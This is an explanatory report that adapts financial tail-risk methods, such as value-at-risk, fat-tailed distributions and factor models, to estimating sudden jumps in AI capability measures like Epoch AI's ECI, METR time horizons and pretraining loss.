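# Tail-risk methods from quantitative finance for forecasting jumps in AI capability

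## Background: financial risk tools and measures of AI capability

Tail-risk methods are statistical tools that banks and investment funds use to estimate how large a rare loss could be. The "tail" is the end of a range of outcomes where the rare, extreme ones lie. The same tools may help planners decide how large a gain in AI capability, beyond what the trend predicts, they should prepare for in the next six months.

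Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Extending this trend gives a gain of about seven points in half a year, but it does not give the probability of a gain of twelve points, or twenty. A planner who must decide how much security or staff to have ready needs that probability more than the trend's prediction.

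*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how hard AI progress is to forecast. On 14 January, Cotra forecast the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The best model could then handle tasks of about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after its predecessor and reached about 12 hours. That is an increase of 1.3 doublings, compared with the roughly 0.4 expected from the older trend of a little under two doublings a year. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but by March Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative.

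### What a risk desk works with

A return is the change in a price over a fixed period, as a fraction of the starting price. A stock that closes at 100 on Monday and 102 on Tuesday has a daily return of 2%. Analysts often prefer the log return, $\ln(P_t/P_{t-1})$, where $P_t$ is the price on day $t$, because log returns of successive days add up to the log return of the whole period. The two kinds of return are nearly equal for small price changes.

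Suppose an imaginary share has these ten daily returns, in percent: 0.4, −0.2, 1.1, −0.6, 0.3, −3.0, 0.8, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.9. Their distribution is the set of values that occur and how often each occurs. The usual measure of its width is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is about 1.1 here. The 3% fall on the sixth day contributes roughly two thirds of the total squared distance, so this measure of risk depends mostly on one day.

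A quantile is the value at or below which a given share of the observations lies. Two of the ten returns are −0.9% or lower, so −0.9% is the 20% quantile. A bank cares more about the 1% quantile, which daily returns reach or fall below about one day in a hundred. Ten returns are too few to read off the 1% quantile, so any estimate of it from them depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

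Correlation measures how closely two series move together. It is the average product of the two series' daily deviations from their own means, divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a fund puts half its money into the imaginary share and half into another. On the sixth day, when the imaginary share drops by 3%, the fund loses 3% if the other share drops by the same percentage and 1.5% if the other share doesn't move. The desk judges which of these to expect mainly from the correlation on past days.

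All of this assumes stationarity, meaning that the process generating the data keeps the same statistical properties over time. If the company behind the share takes on heavy debt on day eleven, the returns from the first ten days are no longer a reliable guide to the share's risk.

A risk desk is the group inside a bank or fund that estimates how much the firm could lose on everything it holds. It uses past returns to estimate the distribution of the next day's result, then finds the loss that the firm should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. This loss is called the value-at-risk. The desk compares it with the firm's reserves and limits, and if it is too high, traders have to sell something. Afterwards the desk counts the days on which the loss exceeded the value-at-risk. If it finds five in a hundred where it expected one, it has reason to doubt the model.

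For AI capability, the tail to worry about is a large gain, and every formula for losses applies once the series is multiplied by −1. But capability data differ from share returns in two ways that matter. First, a share cannot lose more than its whole value, while a capability score can rise without a fixed limit. Second, the quantity of interest is usually the frontier, the best score reached by any model up to a given date. The frontier never falls, because a weak new model leaves it unchanged, so its changes are always zero or positive, with no counterpart to a share's negative returns.

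### Three measures of AI capability

The ECI combines many benchmarks because each one is useful for comparing models only for a short time. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) cannot separate two models that both fail everything or two that both solve everything, and models pass quickly through the range in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in one statistical fit, which gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, linked by an S-shaped curve. The unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks without improving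 them generally.

In Epoch AI's data, 18 models in turn held the record between March 2023 (GPT-4, at 126.2) and June 2026 (Claude Fable 5, at 162.5). That gives 17 increments, where an increment is the change in a capability measure over a fixed period or from one frontier model to the next. Unlike a share's closing price, each score is an estimate, and its error is large relative to the increments. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by 0.8 points, but its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

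Time horizon is the measure behind Cotra's forecast. It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and its unit is human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which a model should succeed with a given probability, normally one half. (It is not the time for which the model itself works, which is usually much shorter.) METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success $p$ against human time $t$:

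$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability and $\beta$ measures how fast success drops as tasks get longer. At $p = 1/2$ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 models. Not all of those models set a record, so the frontier has fewer than 26 points. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate. METR also calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

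Time horizons grow multiplicatively, so analysts usually take their logarithms, which gives increments the same form as log returns. However, equal increments can represent different gains in capability, whereas a 10% return is 10% more money at any price. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

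Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text before it, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

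$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.9 would have a lower, and therefore better, loss of 0.11. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity, and a change in loss is exactly a log return on perplexity.

Outsiders had little of this data until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record and proposed the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring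 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Loss can therefore miss large differences in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Comparing companies is also difficult because the figure changes with the choice of data and the way a model splits text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

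### How short the record is

A share trades on about 250 days a year, so ten years of prices give about 2,500 daily returns for one share and more than a million for 500 shares. The three capability series have 18, at most 26, and 13 frontier observations, and these are unevenly spaced. In the ECI data, 352 days passed between GPT-4 and the next record, but only 16 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in spring 2025. Using forty benchmarks increases the number of scores, but not the number of times the frontier moved.

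The problem is worse for the planner's question, because each observation is a whole half-year. Counting from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, Epoch AI's scores up to June 2026 cover six complete half-years, with frontier gains of 0, 0.3, 10.1, 6.0, 7.3 and 8.6 points. Even the largest gain depends on when the half-years start. OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat the previous record by 6.6 points, two days before the third half-year ended. If the half-years start on the first of March and September instead, that release falls in the next period, and the largest gain becomes 12.7 points.

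Banks would also have too few observations if they estimated risk over half-years, since a decade has only twenty. They mostly estimate it over the next day or the next ten days, for which data are plentiful, and extrapolate to longer periods when necessary. AI forecasters cannot do the same because the record has changed hands only about once every 70 days on average, so using shorter periods mostly adds ones in which nothing happened.

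### The analogy and its weak points

With those reservations, the financial terms line up with the AI ones as follows.

| Finance | AI capability | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Capability index, such as the ECI | A price is exact; an index score is an estimate |
| Return | Increment | Returns come daily and take either sign; frontier increments are irregular and never negative |
| Portfolio | Set of benchmarks | A fund picks its holdings and can sell them; a planner can sell nothing |
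| Crash | Jump: an increment far larger than the earlier trend and its ordinary variation would produce | The feared move is upward |

The correspondence may fail for any of three reasons. First, developers keep changing how they build models, and each of the three series has changed pace at least once since 2024. Second, the companies being measured act strategically. They decide what to train for and when to release, and they can respond to the measurements themselves. Third, a record of six half-years is too short to show, on its own, what a one-in-a-hundred half-year looks like.

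Very little published work applies tail-risk methods from finance directly to AI capability, although researchers have recognised the problem of forecasting jumps for some time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) presents a research agenda based on experts' views of which questions and methods deserved priority; 15 of the 32 experts invited took part. One question was how best to model AI progress, and what could be learned from other disciplines about difficulties such as discontinuous progress. The paper notes that such modelling had "seen few efforts" and suggests adapting Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random futures from a model and counts the outcomes, and building on historical studies of sudden progress in other technologies. On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts rated the modelling question 3.76 for importance and 3.21 for feasibility, both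 slightly below the average. The methods they scored included extrapolation, simulation and prediction markets, but not value-at-risk or extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations.

Later forecasting work has been more careful with numbers, but it focuses mainly on the middle of the distribution. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures and tested each curve's predictions on later data that had not been used to fit it. It forecast mainly six months ahead, to balance a usefully long forecast against having enough data left to check it. It scored the forecasts by root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a miss. Risk managers would also want to know how large and how frequent the worst misses are, which tail-risk methods might help estimate.

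Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI already performs at some minimal level, and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. Erdil's example is a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which has no entry for programming, mathematics or image generation. A fat-tailed model of past increments has the same limitation, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero adds nothing to the data used to estimate the tail.

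## What counts as a jump in capability

When a new model scores well above the trend line, there are four possible explanations. Capability may have jumped once, with progress then continuing at its old pace. The pace of progress may have changed permanently. The score may reflect unusually large but ordinary variation between models. Or the measurement may have changed while capability stayed on trend.

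Let $x_t$ be the increment in period $t$, $\mu$ the average increment, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of increments, and $z_t$ a random draw with mean zero and standard deviation one. In ordinary times,

$$x_t = \mu + \sigma z_t$$

Suppose that the step appears at date $\tau$.

| What happened | Increments | Afterwards | Financial tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | $x_\tau = \mu + \sigma z_\tau + J$, once | Old pace, from a higher level | Jump processes, which model rare large moves separately from daily ones |
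| Trend break | $x_t = \mu' + \sigma z_t$ from $\tau$ on | New pace | Regime models, which let the average and the variation change |
| Large ordinary draw | $x_\tau = \mu + \sigma z_\tau$, with $z_\tau$ large | Old pace | Value-at-risk and fat-tailed distributions |
| Measurement artefact | Recorded increment is $x_\tau + a$; the true one is $x_\tau$ | Old pace | Correcting the data before estimating anything |

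A jump and a large ordinary increment look the same on a chart. To judge which one occurred, an analyst has to estimate how often ordinary variation would produce a step of that size, and the answer depends heavily on the distribution. Under the normal distribution, an increment at least four standard deviations above average occurs about once in 32,000 periods. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed choice in finance, it occurs about once in 320. The ECI record has 17 increments, which are too few to show which distribution is right.

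Measurement error adds to the ordinary variation in scores. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) includes METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the recent pace of about one doubling every four months. A lucky score at the frontier looks like a jump followed by a quiet spell on the chart, because it stands until a better model beats it. In other series, the next reading usually falls back and reveals the overestimate.

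Telling a jump from a trend break requires later data. In the two straight lines that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted, OpenAI's pretraining loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) interprets the same points as a one-off catch-up, in which OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The commenter doesn't claim to know this, only that other explanations have to improve on it. Loss should fall by about another 0.156 in the following year if the new slope lasts, but by about 0.022 if the catch-up is over and the old pace returns. Formal tests for a change of slope exist, but there are few models here to apply them to.

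A jump and a trend break can also occur together. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) looks at METR's chart of Anthropic's models and expects a substantial jump with the Mythos generation, followed by a moderate acceleration. A line 1.63 times as steep after the jump fits the points quite well.

Stock splits cause a familiar measurement artefact in finance. When a company splits each share into two, the price halves overnight but nobody loses money. Data vendors halve the earlier prices too, so that the split isn't recorded as a 50% crash. METR made a similar correction after finding a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit from taking extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and earlier models' by less. The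 mistake had therefore made progress look slightly faster than it was.

OpenAI's loss data may also need correcting. The company changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't account for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text.

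### Jumps in years of progress

AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, has a simple measure of a jump's size. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* expresses it as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If $\Delta y$ is the improvement and $b$ the earlier rate per year, then

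$$D = \frac{\Delta y}{b}$$

In computer chess, for example, AI Impacts finds a jump in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress at the previous rate. The unit of $y$ cancels when jumps are measured in years, so a jump in chess ratings can be compared with a jump in a capability index.

The largest half-year gain in the ECI record was 10.1 points, between March and September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning improve by about 6 points a year, so the gain equals $10.1/6 \approx 1.7$ years of progress at that pace. Since it took only half a year, the frontier ended the period about 1.2 years ahead of where that pace would have put it.

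But the frontier itself had risen by only 0.3 points in the previous twelve months, and at that rate the same gain equals more than thirty years of progress. The ratio becomes very large whenever the past trend is nearly flat. For this reason, AI Impacts sets aside measures that start from zero, where any first step would count as infinitely many years. It leaves the choice of past trend to judgment, so a figure in years means little without the rate used to calculate it.

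The unit also cancels only if the two scales differ by a constant factor or a shift, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, whereas the relationship between minutes and doublings of time horizon is logarithmic. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. That increase is 1.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the older pace of 1.9 doublings a year. The older pace would have taken the time horizon from 79 minutes to 293 over the preceding year, a gain of 214 minutes, so measured in minutes, the increase of 426 equals about two years of progress. Lewis points out that, in minutes, this one version change was a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

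### Smooth on one scale, abrupt on another

Capability has no unit like money into which measurements on different scales can be converted. A bank can switch freely between simple returns and log returns because it converts the result back into money at the end, and a $2 million loss takes twice as much from its reserves as a $1 million loss whichever scale the analyst used.

Suppose seven models are released a year apart, and each gains one unit of log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, over the one before, where $p$ is the probability of getting a single step of a calculation right. A benchmark consists of ten-step calculations and gives credit only if all ten steps are right. If errors are independent, a model's score is $p^{10}$.

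| Model | Log-odds for one step | Single steps right | Ten-step tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 4% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 83% |
| 7 | 5 | 99% | 94% |

Measured in log-odds, the models improve at a constant rate. Their benchmark scores are very low for the first three models, then rise from 4% to 62% in two years. By AI Impacts' measure, the fourth model's gain in score equals more than five years of progress at the previous year's rate, while its gain in log-odds equals one year.

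Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic problems on which models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these sudden jumps often came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent cases occurred under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only for an exact match. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size.

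Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that the scoring rule does not fully explain. They trained models of several sizes, and on some tasks performance stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right choice. Someone who needs all ten steps done correctly gets almost nothing from model 2 and a good deal from model 5, even if the log-odds change smoothly between models.

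Time horizon has a scale problem of its own. In their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They put a flexible rising curve $f$, the same for all models, in its place:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The time horizon $h$ is now the time at which $f(\log_2 h) = \alpha/\beta$. Where $f$ is nearly flat, as it is between about 2 and 30 minutes, a small rise in ability $\alpha$ greatly lengthens the time horizon. If $f$ rose a quarter as fast there as elsewhere (an assumed figure), the same rise in $\alpha$ would produce four times as many doublings of the time horizon.

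The curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. It substantially changed the estimates for six models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

They also found that, after rescaling, their estimates of ability $\alpha$ almost coincide with the logarithms of METR's own time horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$). The straight-line method seems to have measured ability rather well but converted it into the wrong task lengths. An analyst can therefore treat METR's published doublings as roughly equal steps in ability, but not as equal steps in the length of task a model can do. There are no tasks longer than about 30 hours to show the shape of $f$, and another flat stretch there would make steady progress in ability appear as a jump in time horizon.

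Whether there was a jump sometimes depends on the measure, and GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest case. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese account of Kaplan's post on pretraining loss, gives losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Epoch AI gives similar scores of 128 for GPT-4o, in *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, and 147 for o3, in its frontier data. Epoch AI's 19-point rise would take over three years at 6 points a year. The difference in loss, at most 0.002, equals about a month of progress at the older rate of 0.022 a year, if the figures are on OpenAI's scale. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss cannot measure.

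The conflict between loss and capability score is worse for GPT-4.5, which has a lower (better) loss than o3 (0.876) but also a lower capability score (137). Rescaling one of the measures cannot reconcile them, because they rank the two models in opposite orders. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who watched only OpenAI's loss would have seen little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

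### Capability without a good vertical axis

Lewis concludes from such cases that AI capability has no good vertical axis. To say that one advance was larger than another, an analyst needs an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which one unit always represents the same amount. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, because a point could represent more capability at some scores than at others.

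The ECI has the same problem even though it combines many benchmarks. In the simplest case, its S-shaped curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. The data don't require that curve. Lewis cites a test by Ho and colleagues in which a straight line with its ends cut off fitted the scores about as well ($R^2$ of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-shaped curve). Lewis grants that switching curves wouldn't change the broad picture, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

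A ranking cannot show jumps, because each new record counts as one step up. Any rising series can be rescaled, without changing the order of its values, into a straight line or into a series with nearly all the progress in one step.

Epoch AI, by contrast, calls its index linear, so that in theory a gain of ten points should be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The claim of linearity still depends on the S-shaped curve, so Lewis's argument is stronger. But the index does provide a fixed convention, and an analyst can check whether a step was large by that convention and whether it remains large under other reasonable curves.

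Lewis also suspects that the faster progress on both the ECI and time horizon since 2024 is at least partly an artefact. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that the new models were built for. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend steepens near where the two sets meet. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer models may really have been that much better. If the suspicion is right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of faster progress than it looks.

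One option is to define a jump by its consequences. AI Impacts is concerned about jumps because they could give one party a decisive strategic advantage or make a single deployment unusually important. A planner can choose a threshold that matters, record the date by which safeguards must be ready for it, and count how many months before that date AI reaches it. Changing the capability scale doesn't affect whether a model passes the threshold, as long as the new scale ranks models in the same order. The result is measured in months, and time, like money, has a natural unit.

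Suppose that in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, a planner had chosen a 12-hour time horizon as the threshold. At 1.9 doublings a year, the planner would have expected it about eight months later. Opus 4.6 reached it after two and a half months, so the safeguards would have been five and a half months late. (The crossing itself is uncertain, since the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours.)

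The planned date still depends on a forecast, and therefore on which curve is used. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) shows that four reasonable curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. But once the planner has committed to a date, changing the scale used to measure capability doesn't change whether the planner is late.

Picking a threshold close enough to the consequences is harder. Lewis observes that coding agents transformed many programmers' work while time horizon stayed on its trend, so a planner watching for a jump in time horizon would have missed the change. For cybersecurity, Lewis suggests more direct indicators, such as incidents and insurance premiums. AI Impacts similarly argues that an ability important enough to revolutionise the economy should also cause a jump in some broad measure that people already track,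 such as the ability to turn resources into profit. However, direct indicators often don't move until companies have adopted the technology, and models cross each threshold only once. To estimate the probability of an early crossing, a planner still needs an index that provides a series of increments.

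## Factor models of benchmark scores

Increments in an index such as the ECI are meaningful only if the benchmark scores in it tend to move together. If they moved independently, a single number would average away most of their changes. Risk desks have the same problem with the thousands of prices in their portfolios, and they handle it with factor models, which split each price movement into a part shared by many prices and a part specific to that price.

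### How a factor model works

For the return $r_{it}$ of share $i$ on day $t$, a model with $k$ factors is

$$r_{it} = a_i + b_{i1} f_{1t} + \dots + b_{ik} f_{kt} + e_{it}$$

Here $a_i$ is the share's average return. The $f$ terms are common factors, which are unobserved quantities that move many series at once, such as market sentiment. Each loading $b$ is the amount share $i$'s return changes when a factor rises by one unit. The specific term $e_{it}$ covers everything else, such as a lawsuit against one company, and the model assumes that it is uncorrelated with the factors and with the specific terms of other shares. *Non-stationary Financial Risk Factors and Macroeconomic Vulnerability for the UK* (2024) uses a model of this kind, in which a few unobserved factors account for all the movement shared by a large set of series.

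The equation implies a covariance for every pair of shares. (Covariance is correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations.) With a single factor of variance $\sigma_f^2$ and specific variances $s_i^2$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_j) = b_i b_j \sigma_f^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(r_i) = b_i^2 \sigma_f^2 + s_i^2$$

With several factors, the covariance matrix is $\Sigma = B\Omega B^{\top} + D$, where $B$ holds the loadings, $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the factors, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of specific variances. A factor model can greatly reduce the number of parameters to estimate. Five hundred shares have 124,750 pairwise covariances, while a one-factor model needs only 500 loadings, 500 specific variances and the variance of the factor.

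The model also explains why diversification has a limit. Suppose a fund spreads its money equally over $N$ shares that all have a loading of 1 and the same specific variance $s^2$. The variance of its return is

$$\sigma_f^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}$$

If the factor has a standard deviation of 1% a day and each specific term has one of 2%, a single share has a standard deviation of 2.24%. A portfolio split equally among a hundred shares has a standard deviation of 1.02%. Adding more shares can't reduce it below 1%, because good news at one company tends to offset bad news at another, but a fall in the market affects every holding.

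An average over many benchmarks works the same way. The quirks of individual tests largely cancel, leaving their shared movement. This suits someone building an index, but for a planner preparing for a sudden gain, the shared movement is the risk, and watching more benchmarks doesn't reduce it.

### Telling factors from noise

Analysts often look for common factors with principal component analysis. They rescale each series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then find the weighted sum of the series that has the largest variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, $\lambda_1$. Each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier components. The eigenvalues for $N$ series add up to $N$, so the first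 component accounts for a share $\lambda_1/N$ of the total variance. For example, two series with a correlation of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 90% of the total variance.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, fits the equation above with its specific terms included. Its percentages are easy to misread because they sometimes refer to the total variance and sometimes only to the variance that the series share.

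Pure noise has a largest component too, because unrelated series correlate by chance in any finite sample. Random-matrix theory gives its size. For $N$ unrelated series with $T$ independent observations each, when both numbers are large, the eigenvalues stay below an upper edge of

$$\lambda_+ = \left(1 + \sqrt{N/T}\right)^2$$

Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues (1999), in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, applied this test to 406 shares over 1,309 trading days. For a dataset of that size, the edge is about 2.4. The largest eigenvalue was about 60, which is 25 times the edge and 15% of the total variance. Its component had roughly equal weights on all the shares, so it represented the market as a whole. After adjusting for that component and a few others, they found that the noise formula described 94% of the eigenvalues well. The remaining 6% held 26% of the variance. *The fine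 structure of spectral properties for random correlation matrices* (2011) connects such smaller outliers with groups of related shares, typically from one sector. *Recovering Structural Organization in Noisy Correlation Networks* (2026) uses the same edge to divide a correlation matrix into a structured part and a random part.

For 10 benchmarks and 156 models, the edge is $(1+\sqrt{10/156})^2 \approx 1.57$. Noise alone would therefore not produce a component that explains much more than 16% of the variance, so a dominant factor would be obvious.

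A forecaster who wanted to follow finance more closely would use changes in scores over time. With 12 benchmarks and 16 quarterly changes, which cover slightly more time than has passed since GPT-4, the edge is now $(1+\sqrt{12/16})^2 \approx 3.5$, so noise alone could look like a factor holding 29% of the variance. If the changes in every pair of benchmarks had a true correlation of 0.5, the first component would hold about 54% and should still stand out, but a weaker factor might not. Laloux and colleagues also warn that the edge is blurred in small samples, so many analysts use parallel analysis. They generate random tables of the same shape as their data and keep only the components larger than those from the random tables.

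### Epoch AI's one-factor model

The statistical fit behind the ECI is a factor model with a single factor. Ho and colleagues write the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Taking log-odds of both sides gives

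$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$$

This is the financial equation with $\alpha_b$ as the loading and $C_m$ as the factor. The factor has one value per model, whereas in finance it has one per day.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, since nobody runs every model on every test. Ordinary principal component analysis needs a full table, but this method needs only enough shared benchmarks to connect the models. It excludes models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The equation's predictions stay the same if all capabilities and difficulties shift by the same amount, or if they are all divided by a positive number and the slopes are multiplied by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope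 of 1. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

The equation fits well for one so simple. It explains an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The same scores were used to fit the equation, so these figures measure how well one number describes the data and don't test forecasts. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of METR's models and keeping the rest for checking. They report an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data. The common factor evidently includes something that matters beyond the benchmarks used to estimate it.

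The errors also differ by model family, which in finance would be called a sector effect. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

In finance, a share's loading is usually the same at any price. Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, so the effect of a capability gain depends on where the score already is, as in the example of the ten-step calculations. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark. Steep curves saturate quickly, while shallow ones can separate models over a wider range. A large shock to the common factor can therefore have little effect on scores on an old benchmark or a very hard one, but a large effect on one in between.

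### How much one factor explains

Several studies have looked for factors without assuming that there is only one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The factor's eigenvalue is about 7.5, nearly five times the noise edge of 1.57.

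*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar result from a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Of 421 model configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with a 95th percentile of 1.79 for random data.

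The first component is weaker in other data. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham found that it explained about half the variance in the scores behind the ECI. That set is more varied than a typical leaderboard, and Burnham filled its many gaps with estimates from similar models. All the listed weights were positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, much like the market component's weights in share prices.

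Burnham's second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but it was interpretable. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so the component seems to reflect the developer's priorities.

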